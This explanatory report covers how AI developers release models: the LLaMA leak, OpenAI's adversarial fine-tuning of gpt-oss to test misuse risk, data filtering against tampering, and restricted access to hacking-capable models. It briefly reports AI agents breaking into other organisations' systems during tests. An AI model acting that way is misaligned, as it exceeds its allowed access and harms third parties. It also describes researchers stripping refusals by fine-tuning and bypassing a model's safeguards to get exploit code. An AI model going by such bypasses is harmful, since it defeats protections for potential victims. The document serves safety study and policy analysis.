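Irene Solaiman, first author on OpenAI's GPT-2 report, later described six levels of release in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023): fully closed, staged, hosted, through an API, downloadable and fully open. As releases become more open, outsiders can examine more of the system and the developer has less control over its risks. Staging fits awkwardly on this scale because it describes how access changes over time. OpenAI made GPT-2 downloadable at every stage, releasing a larger version each time.

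Solaiman also describes how a staged release can fail. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but they leaked 12 days later. She notes that serious research on a model's social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. A leak can therefore end a stage before anyone has finished the research that justified it.

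### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. It wanted outside researchers to help evaluate the models. Applicants filled in a Google form and Meta decided case by case, according to CyberScoop and Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks*. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* lists academics, government officials and members of civil society among those who could qualify. Approved applicants downloaded the weights under a licence that banned commercial use.

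Around 3 March someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a torrent. Torrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so nobody can remove the file by shutting down a central server. Another user proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's LLaMA page on the code-sharing site GitHub, next to the application form, supposedly to save Meta bandwidth. Vice called the posting the first leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

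Meta's vetting controlled who got the first copies. After that it relied on every recipient to keep the licence and to store the files securely. If each of n recipients independently has a probability p of leaking the weights, the probability of at least one leak is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each recipient independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak is about 0.4% with four recipients and about 63% with a thousand. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show why careful vetting does not make wide distribution safe. Limiting the number of recipients is more secure, but it also gives fewer researchers the access that Meta wanted them to have. Solaiman and colleagues described the same trade-off in 2019, when they warned that each additional partner made a leak or hack of GPT-2 more likely.

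Meta sent takedown requests under American copyright law, which could remove copies from websites that complied but not from private computers. The licence still bound researchers who respected it. *Runaway LLaMA* points out that a Stanford team had fine-tuned LLaMA into a model called Alpaca and was holding back the weights while it talked to Meta, whereas people with worse intentions could use the leaked files at once. By Shevlane's standard, Meta had restricted use but had no technical means to enforce the restriction.

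People disagreed about how much harm the leak would do. The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted large amounts of personalised spam and phishing and blamed Meta for distributing the models too freely, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023). *Runaway LLaMA* acknowledged such risks but argued that earlier open models had done much more good than harm. Neither offered measurements, but the leak shows that a developer should share weights through gated access only if it could accept their becoming public.

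### Meta's changes of course

In July 2023 Meta published Llama 2 for research and commercial use. Users still had to request a download and accept a licence with some restrictions, but they no longer had to show that they were researchers. Meta also released chat versions trained to refuse harmful requests, whereas the original LLaMA had no such versions. Meta now relied on licence terms and safeguards trained into the chat models instead of vetting each user, a change that the leak may have influenced.

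Meta kept publishing the weights of its main models until 8 April 2026, when it launched Muse Spark as a closed model. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from its earlier strategy. Muse Spark ran in Meta's assistant, and only selected partners could use it through an API. Fortune (2026) judged this more restrictive than the paid services of Meta's rivals. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

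Four months later Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that can run on a personal computer. Meta trained Glimmer with the help of its larger Muse models and published the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that a few companies should not control the most advanced AI. He also promised to let Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for releasing models, as The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports.

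On 15 October Meta published the 816 billion weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark Open. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) ranked it well ahead of every other American open-weight model at the time. Meta still offers models through its API, including Muse Ember, a cheap model for routine tasks that it launched in November (Mint, *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model*, 2026).

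Meta had run Muse Spark as a closed service for six months before it published the weights of a version. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that Meta gave the open version extra safety training and tested it against the company's own framework for severe risks. Like GPT-2's, the release was staged in the sense that checks came before the weights were published. Meta published detailed results with the weights but promised the full evaluation report for later, when it could no longer withdraw the model if outside readers found problems in the report.

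## gpt-oss, tested for misuse before its weights were published

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The larger one has about 117 billion weights, which OpenAI compressed to fit on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. The smaller one runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. In July OpenAI had postponed the release for more safety testing, according to CFG, a think tank in Brussels. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could.

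### What OpenAI wanted to know

Developers of earlier open-weight models, including Google and Meta, had estimated the risk of misuse from how often the finished model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that this tests only the published version, which a determined attacker will fine-tune. They asked how capable a well-equipped adversary could make gpt-oss-120b in biology and hacking, and whether the modified model would be more capable than existing ones.

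OpenAI judged the answers against its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks. A model reaches the framework's "High" level in biology if it gives novices enough help to create known biological threats. The framework also covers AI systems that speed up AI research, but OpenAI did not fine-tune gpt-oss for this because the model was far from High in that area and a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

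The imagined adversary understands machine learning, can collect specialised data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. Wallace and colleagues simulated this adversary using OpenAI's own training methods. They made a version of gpt-oss that refused almost no requests, then trained it further on problems from each field. They also trained the biology version to search the web better. OpenAI has not published any of these versions.

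This adversary is far better equipped than the novices in the definition of High because OpenAI wanted an upper limit. If its own researchers could not bring the model to High, a novice was unlikely to do so.

### The results in biology

Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. Four of the tests were OpenAI's own:

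| Test | What it measures | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how that people rarely write down | 80% | About equal | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
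| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about biological threats | About 20% | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished procedures that scientists have used themselves | 36.4% | Worse | Better than all three |

On tacit knowledge, Wallace and colleagues write that gpt-oss beat o3 by one point, while Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that it trailed o3 by 1.2 points in the same study. Either gap is too small to affect the conclusion.

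The fine-tuned model did well on questions it could answer from text, and beat the experts on Gryphon Free Response. It was worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after extra training on that skill. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding web search, so an attacker with much less money might achieve much of it.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web search. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out too late for SecureBio's analysis. OpenAI itself then compared them with gpt-oss and found them competitive.

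### The results in hacking

For hacking, Wallace and colleagues used "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to retrieve a hidden piece of text. They trained gpt-oss on 264 of these and tested it on a separate professional-level set. Its score rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts its score three percentage points below o3's.

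OpenAI also tested the models on five simulated networks, each of which required a sequence of attacks. No model completed any of them unaided. The model card reports no successes with hints either, but OpenAI's study implies that there were some.

Removing refusals made no difference here because the original model had never refused these tasks. It failed for more general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing its tools and abandoning good approaches too early. An attacker can compensate for an unreliable model by trying again, so Wallace and colleagues estimated how much repetition would help. They fitted the share of challenges solved within k attempts to this curve:

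share solved = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success in one attempt. The parameter α is 1 if attempts are independent and lower if they tend to fail in the same way, so that each extra attempt adds less. The model would have needed about 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That could be practical for someone privately searching published code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

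These results describe one model in 2025. Open-weight models have since become better at hacking, and Kimi K3 has completed a whole simulated attack.

### How far the test can be trusted

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models could become. This makes gpt-oss look worse by comparison and strengthens their claim that it added little. Other limits may have made gpt-oss look safer than it was. The training sets were small, the software around the model was simple, and nobody tried restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had removed from the original training data. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

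David Krueger, a professor of machine learning whom Zhang quotes, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that such tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. OpenAI's result is therefore best read as evidence that a strong team tried to reach High and failed. A team with more time, better data or a larger budget might have got further.

### The argument from marginal risk

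OpenAI had two reasons for thinking the release acceptable. The fine-tuned model stayed below High, and it was not much more capable than models anyone could already download. The second reason is an argument from marginal risk, a method that Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out for open-weight models. They apply it to deliberate misuse and compare an open model with closed models or older technology, such as web search:

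marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

If a search engine already gives a novice the same instructions, a model that repeats them adds little risk. Anyone who claims that a release is dangerous therefore has to estimate both terms. The proceedings of a 2024 meeting on openness in AI, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), summarise the method in six steps:

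1. Specify the threat.
2. Assess the risk that exists without open models.
3. Assess the defences that already exist.
4. Give evidence of the risk that publishing the weights would add.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues examined seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, scams and biological weapons, and found that most earlier studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. They concluded that the evidence was too weak to characterise the danger and asked for better studies. Within a year, the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a "high-level consensus" on judging openness by marginal risk.

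OpenAI's study did much of what Kapoor and colleagues had asked for. It specified an adversary, compared the model with alternatives and stated its uncertainties. But it did not assess defences, such as the chance that a company that makes DNA to order would notice a dangerous request. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that they compared only test scores. Models with equal scores can pose different risks if one is easier to run or fine-tune, and gpt-oss-120b needs much less hardware than Kimi K2.

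The comparison also depends on when it is made. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. Partway through the testing, two Chinese companies released Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which lowered the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss. OpenAI added both models to the comparison and concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

### When small increases add up

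This moving baseline, already a problem in GPT-2's staged release, is the method's main weakness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts, warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a substantial increase in overall risk. The following figures are invented to show how. Suppose that 2% of attempts at some kind of attack succeed without open-weight models. Five developers then publish models one after another, and each compares its model only with the one before:

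| Release | Success rate before | Success rate after | Increase the developer reports | Total increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 3% | 1 point | 1 point |
| B | 3% | 4% | 1 point | 2 points |
| C | 4% | 5% | 1 point | 3 points |
| D | 5% | 6% | 1 point | 4 points |
| E | 6% | 7% | 1 point | 5 points |

A rule that permits any release adding less than two points would permit all five, although attacks now succeed three and a half times as often. The problem gets worse if developers report relative increases. A's developer would report a rise of 50% and E's only 17%, although both models added the same risk.

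Wallace and colleagues anticipated this objection. They write that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk, so that a series of releases does not gradually reach High without an obvious jump. In the invented example, a fixed ceiling of 5% would allow A, B and C and stop D. The OECD article calls the gradual rise in tolerated harm the "boiling frog" effect, and it also recommends using marginal assessments only as part of broader risk management. Proposals to sort models into risk zones before release also rely on absolute levels of risk.

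A supporter of open release could reply that a ceiling works only if other developers respect it. If D's developer withholds it and a competitor publishes an equally capable model, the success rate still rises to 6%, and the public loses whatever benefits D would have brought. This is a good argument that one developer acting alone has limited effect, but a weaker one for having no ceiling, because every developer in the series could make it.

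The baseline can also fall. Kapoor and colleagues expect marginal risk to change as defences improve, and better defences could offset some of the increases in the table. But developers would need evidence of those improvements before counting on them, and OpenAI's study did not measure defences. Zhang notes that agreeing on the baseline is also hard, because developers need a shared account of what would have happened without the release.

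### What the outside reviewers saw

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI gave them an early draft of the study, unpublished details of the training data and results from a fine-tuned version of o4-mini, one of its closed models. The reviewers also had an hour to question the researchers. The review came early enough for OpenAI to change its experiments on gpt-oss in response.

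The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI reports acting on 11, including 9 of the 12 that they had marked as urgent. It added training data on finding errors in laboratory procedures, created a new test whose answers were not online, and separated failures caused by refusals from failures caused by lack of ability. It declined three urgent recommendations:

- Running every test with software that generates several answers and picks the best. OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little further gain.
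- Dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria for High because it reflects real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI replied that no other test gave the same information.
- Calculating how far an attacker could get by using an open model wherever a closed one refuses. OpenAI replied that its closed models rarely refused these harmless stand-in tasks, so the result would reveal little about real ones.

METR (2025) published its own account in October, eleven weeks after the release. METR had made 17 of the 22 recommendations. OpenAI counts nine of these as adopted, whereas METR's table adds up to eight. The difference may come from a request for clear criteria for High, which OpenAI lists as done and METR considers only partly addressed. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them.

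OpenAI did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea, and it accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 working days. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR writes that this did not change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to how the draft and published studies differed on the criteria for High.

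SecureBio tested the model directly, so gpt-oss was partly an audited release. But OpenAI alone decided whether to publish the weights, and outsiders, who don't have the thresholds, cannot check how close the model came to High.

### Downloads and modified copies

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 people were downloading gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. CFG reports that hundreds of modified copies have appeared with the refusals removed, so OpenAI was right to assume that refusals would not last. People can use these copies without knowing how to remove the refusals themselves.

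These counts do not show how many people used the modified copies, or for what. Many users may simply dislike a model that refuses harmless questions. However, Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach High if progress continues at a similar pace. Developers who want to keep publishing weights would then need safeguards that are more tamper-resistant, meaning better able to survive later changes to the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers can consistently undo safeguards added after the main training within several hundred steps of fine-tuning (updates to the weights), and often far fewer. One explanation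 is that these safeguards hide knowledge the model still has, so a little more training brings it back.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to stop models from acquiring the knowledge in the first place. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, changing only how they filtered the data. A program first searched every document for terms associated with biological threats. The researchers treated documents with at least two of these terms as suspect, which was about 8% of the documents in the main training set. In the strictest version, they removed all the suspect documents. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the suspect documents for the last stage of training and put some of the harmless ones back. The full two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

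The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons but not dangerous to publish. The filtered models did much worse on these questions but no worse on unrelated subjects. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on text about biological threats, as an attacker might. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, over ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training.

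An attacker would still need far less data than the original developer. The 300 million tokens are about 1/1,800 of each model's training data. The filter also discarded many harmless documents, and the models were weak for their size because the researchers had used their computing budget to compare filters.

A more basic limit of filtering is that a model can still use a fact it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt or lets the model search for it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could do this. They then added "circuit breaking", further training that scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes harmful text. This helped against information supplied in the prompt, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the missing information. Filtering may therefore offer more protection when dangerous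 knowledge is hard to find than when a web search returns it.

### Why filtering seemed not to work for gpt-oss

OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. To measure the effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had similar general abilities but whose training data had not been cut in the same way. They expected gpt-oss to do worse in biology, but it did about as well.

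Casper and colleagues conclude that the results of filtering depend on how developers do it. One plausible explanation is that halving a dataset removes few facts completely, since the same fact usually appears in many documents. O'Brien and colleagues removed every document their filter flagged. Exact comparisons are difficult because developers rarely publish how much data they removed.

### Newer results on tamper resistance

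Two studies from late 2026 suggest that stronger protection is possible. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) applied filtering to models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. It removed all viral proteins and their evolutionary relatives from the training data of models with 35 million to 3 billion weights. The models became worse at tasks involving viral proteins but not at others. Larger models lost more of the ability, and restoring it took more resources. This is encouraging because the models that worry people most are large, but the result may not carry over to language models, which are much broader than protein models.

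Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went beyond filtering by making a model actively bad at a subject during its main training. At intervals, Glarou and Jaggi reversed the sign in the usual training rule on medical text, which they used as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, so that the model's error grew:

w ← w + η · ∂L/∂w

To make a model with 1 billion weights match an unfiltered model, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as when the model was protected by filtering alone. Stronger suppression also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, though larger models had a better trade-off. Because the suppressed subject was medicine, a hospital that wanted to fine-tune such a model on its own medical records would face the same resistance as an attacker.

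### What remains unsolved

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models, covering training data, tamper-resistant training, tests that modify the model as an attacker would, staged release, and tracing copies after release. They accept that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so developers can only try to make undoing it take a lot of resources.

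Filtering appears to work best when developers remove a whole field of science. It has been less effective at changing general tendencies, such as toxic language, or removing narrow topics. Larger models may need stricter filters because they learn more from each document and might infer dangerous facts from harmless ones. Filtering is also difficult across many languages, since a fact that developers remove in English may remain in another language.

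Misuse for hacking is especially difficult to prevent because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Moonshot removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro in an early attempt to address this problem in a very large model. The company's published scores describe the model before anyone fine-tunes it, so they do not measure how much effort an attacker would need to restore the missing skill.

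## Claude Mythos and GPT-5.6, closed models released by permission

Moonshot tried to limit misuse by cutting hacking data from its model. In April 2026, Anthropic had instead left the hacking skill in Claude Mythos Preview and restricted who could use the model, which it considered too good at hacking to release widely. OpenAI set similar limits on its own security models, and in June the US government began to decide who could use both companies' strongest models.

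### Project Glasswing

On 7 April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing widely used software. Anthropic named eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations. The partners were to use the model only for defence.

Anthropic said in its announcement that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser (quoted in Willison, 2026). It expected other developers to have similar models soon, and some might release theirs carelessly. Anthropic wanted its partners to find and fix the flaws in their own software first.

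By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It chose organisations whose software many people depend on, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

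Finding a flaw does not repair it, so the count of 10,000 flaws does not measure how much safer the software became. Anthropic wrote that checking, reporting and patching what the model found now held partners up. It also thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would eventually need such tools, while Glasswing had about 200.

OpenAI gave more people access from the start. A week after Glasswing began, it added tiers to its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, giving more powerful functions to users who passed stricter checks. The highest tier gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's more restrictive approach.

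### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, including classifiers that block requests related to hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners.

Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using either version. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both versions for everyone that day.

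The government used export controls, which require a licence to send certain goods or technology abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the order, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The order could apply to people in the United States because giving controlled technology to a foreigner there counts as a "deemed export". *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls against advanced AI models.

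Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight other models Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code.

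This is an argument from marginal risk, but Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a strong interest in the result. The comparison also covers only what the Amazon researchers reported, so it cannot rule out that another bypass would allow more dangerous uses. Anthropic acknowledged that someone would probably find a much broader bypass eventually.

The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it flagged harmless programming requests more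 often. The company promised government testers early access to future models and their safeguards, and staff and computing power to help them.

### Customer approval for GPT-5.6

On 26 June OpenAI announced three GPT-5.6 models, the strongest being Sol, and limited them to a small group of partners. OpenAI says in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it did so at the government's request and had "shared" the partners' participation with the government.

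Press reports describe a stronger government role. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the government approved access customer by customer. TechSpot (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff the same thing, and that the request followed concerns at the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology. It adds that the criteria for approving customers were unclear. OpenAI's wording is compatible with these reports but leaves out whether the government could refuse a customer.

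President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June that set up voluntary government reviews of powerful models before release. Having the government approve individual customers went further than those reviews. OpenAI agreed to this without a binding order, though it had just seen the government force a competitor to withdraw a model.

| | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
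| What the government used | A binding export control order | A request that OpenAI accepted |
| When it stepped in | Three days after release | Before general release |
| Who kept access | Nobody at first; some American organisations regained Mythos 5 on 26 June | About 20 partners |
| How long it lasted | 18 days | From 26 June until OpenAI's wider launch in July |
| What happened before it ended | Anthropic added a classifier and made commitments on testing | A government body, CAISI, evaluated the model |

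Quartz (2026) gives the number of partners and reports that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer CAISI's questions.

Both episodes involved government authorisation, and both companies objected to the procedure. OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps tools from developers and defenders. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

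### GPT-6 Astra and its testers

OpenAI restricted part of its next major model on its own initiative. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the first time the company had given any model that rating. A Critical model can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human help. In one test Astra combined several flaws in a hardened web browser, so that opening a file let it run commands on the computer.

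OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development to strengthen its safeguards. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The public would get Astra with these safeguards, and a small group of "alpha testers" would use it for advanced security work. OpenAI promised to extend this use to Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of its trusted-access programme.

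At the end of November, that extension was still incomplete. According to OpenAI's guide to the programme, Blue users got fewer refusals from Astra only if their organisation also had approval for the higher tier, Daybreak Red. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to widen access. Fortune (2026) reports that the company regards sales of defensive security tools as a critical source of revenue.

### How trusted access works

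In a trusted-access programme, approved customers use a closed model with some of its safeguards relaxed. This is a form of what Shevlane called structured access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a guide for applicants, sets out the process in detail, and OpenAI's is similar:

1. Applicants prove who they are. Anthropic asks for a passport or similar document and sometimes a live selfie, and organisations add their address and registration number. OpenAI requires individuals to protect their accounts with a physical security key.
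2. They describe their security work. To carry out simulated attacks, a testing firm must also show its competence, for example with a recognised accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw.
3. The developer decides which tier they qualify for. Anthropic aims to answer within two days for its lowest tier and two weeks for the next, though high demand has made the second wait longer.
4. An administrator switches the access on for particular staff or projects. By default they may use it only for their own organisation's security work, on systems that they own or have permission to test.
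5. The developer monitors what they do. Anthropic normally keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days, and its staff can review activity that automated systems flag.
6. The developer can narrow or withdraw access. Anthropic reserves the right to do so at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its rules.

Anthropic has three tiers:

| Tier | Who can apply | Examples of permitted work | Approved users |
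|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking vulnerabilities | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, developing attack tools | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems | Authorised attacks on power grids or flight operating systems | Up to 25 |

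In every tier, Anthropic bans extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and the mass destruction of data. It reviews each application for the top tier with the US government, so the government still takes part in approving some customers long after the June order ended.

OpenAI offers Red only to organisations and requires a further approval for GPT-6 Cyber. It removed some people's Blue access because of a technical error in its verification process, for which it apologises in its troubleshooting guide. Those people had to apply again, with no guarantee of getting their access back.

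Customers can also benefit from a restricted model without using it directly. Since August, companies have been able to run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a tool that scans their code and lists flaws with suggested fixes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is much lower when users receive only a patch or an alert, because they cannot steer the model towards an attack.

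By November, vetted security teams and life scientists could apply to use the latest version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. In seven months, Anthropic had moved from choosing about 50 partners itself to running a standing application process.

### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Anthropic and OpenAI had given outside groups access to models before 2026. METR, one of the reviewers of gpt-oss, lists GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 among the models it has evaluated in partnership with their developers. METR takes no payment for this work but relies on the companies for access. It says it evaluated several DeepSeek models without company involvement. It did not need DeepSeek's permission because DeepSeek had published the models' weights.

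In September, after AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let "embedded evaluators" work inside the company. OpenAI soon made the same commitment. Anthropic says the evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys models. This would let them investigate the causes of a fault, which they could not do by testing only the finished model.

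On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they promised to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, unlike the audits that some laws require. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) says it was still unclear who would pay the evaluators, how much they could see and whom they would report to.

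Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay for the work, and it has run a joint business group with Accenture since they announced a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses, a standard Accenture does not meet. Anthropic is also discussing trials with non-profits that would use their own money.

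The companies and evaluators then disagreed over publication. Amodei had said evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised editorial independence. But as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

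Anthropic told Reuters that this did not describe all its discussions. Evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. If Anthropic counts Faculty, its first embedded evaluator, as new, Faculty will need its approval to publish. OpenAI said it removes confidential information but does not seek approval over the full text, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not whether it was a trade secret or evidence of danger. One of Reuters' sources said the two can overlap.

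OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the reason was their contact with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. OpenAI was still finalising contracts with assessors at the time.

The evaluators' conclusions would remain uncertain even if they were fully independent. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that test results are hard to apply outside the settings of the test.

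### The power to switch a model off

Anthropic's response to the Amazon report shows the main advantage of closed release. The company trained a new safeguard and applied it to every Fable 5 user in less than three weeks. OpenAI also runs monitors that can stop Astra mid-task if it appears to exceed its instructions.

Both companies have this control because every user depends on their servers, and that dependence let the government cut everyone off with a single order. Anthropic complained that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a model it had made available to hundreds of millions of people. Haitham Mengad, who co-founded a music software company, told Dawn that Fable had been "game-changing" for him and that he realised how dependent he was only when it disappeared. Oren Michels, chief executive of Barndoor AI, said a product becomes much less reliable if it has to run on one particular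 model. A customer can reduce this risk by using several suppliers or an open-weight model.

Dawn reports that the June events increased interest in open models, especially Chinese ones. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. Most of that period came before the 12 June order, so the order can explain only a small part of the fall. Open models were already attracting customers because closed ones were becoming more expensive to use, and Z.ai released the strong and much cheaper GLM-5.2 at about the same time. OpenRouter's customers can also change models easily, so they may have moved sooner than large companies with long contracts. The interviews in Dawn are better evidence that the order made some businesses want an alternative, but they don't show how many switched.

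Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that open models will remain a way to avoid government control. He expects China to oppose publishing models as capable as Mythos if it considers them dangerous.

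## Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, open weights with licence conditions and a safety delay

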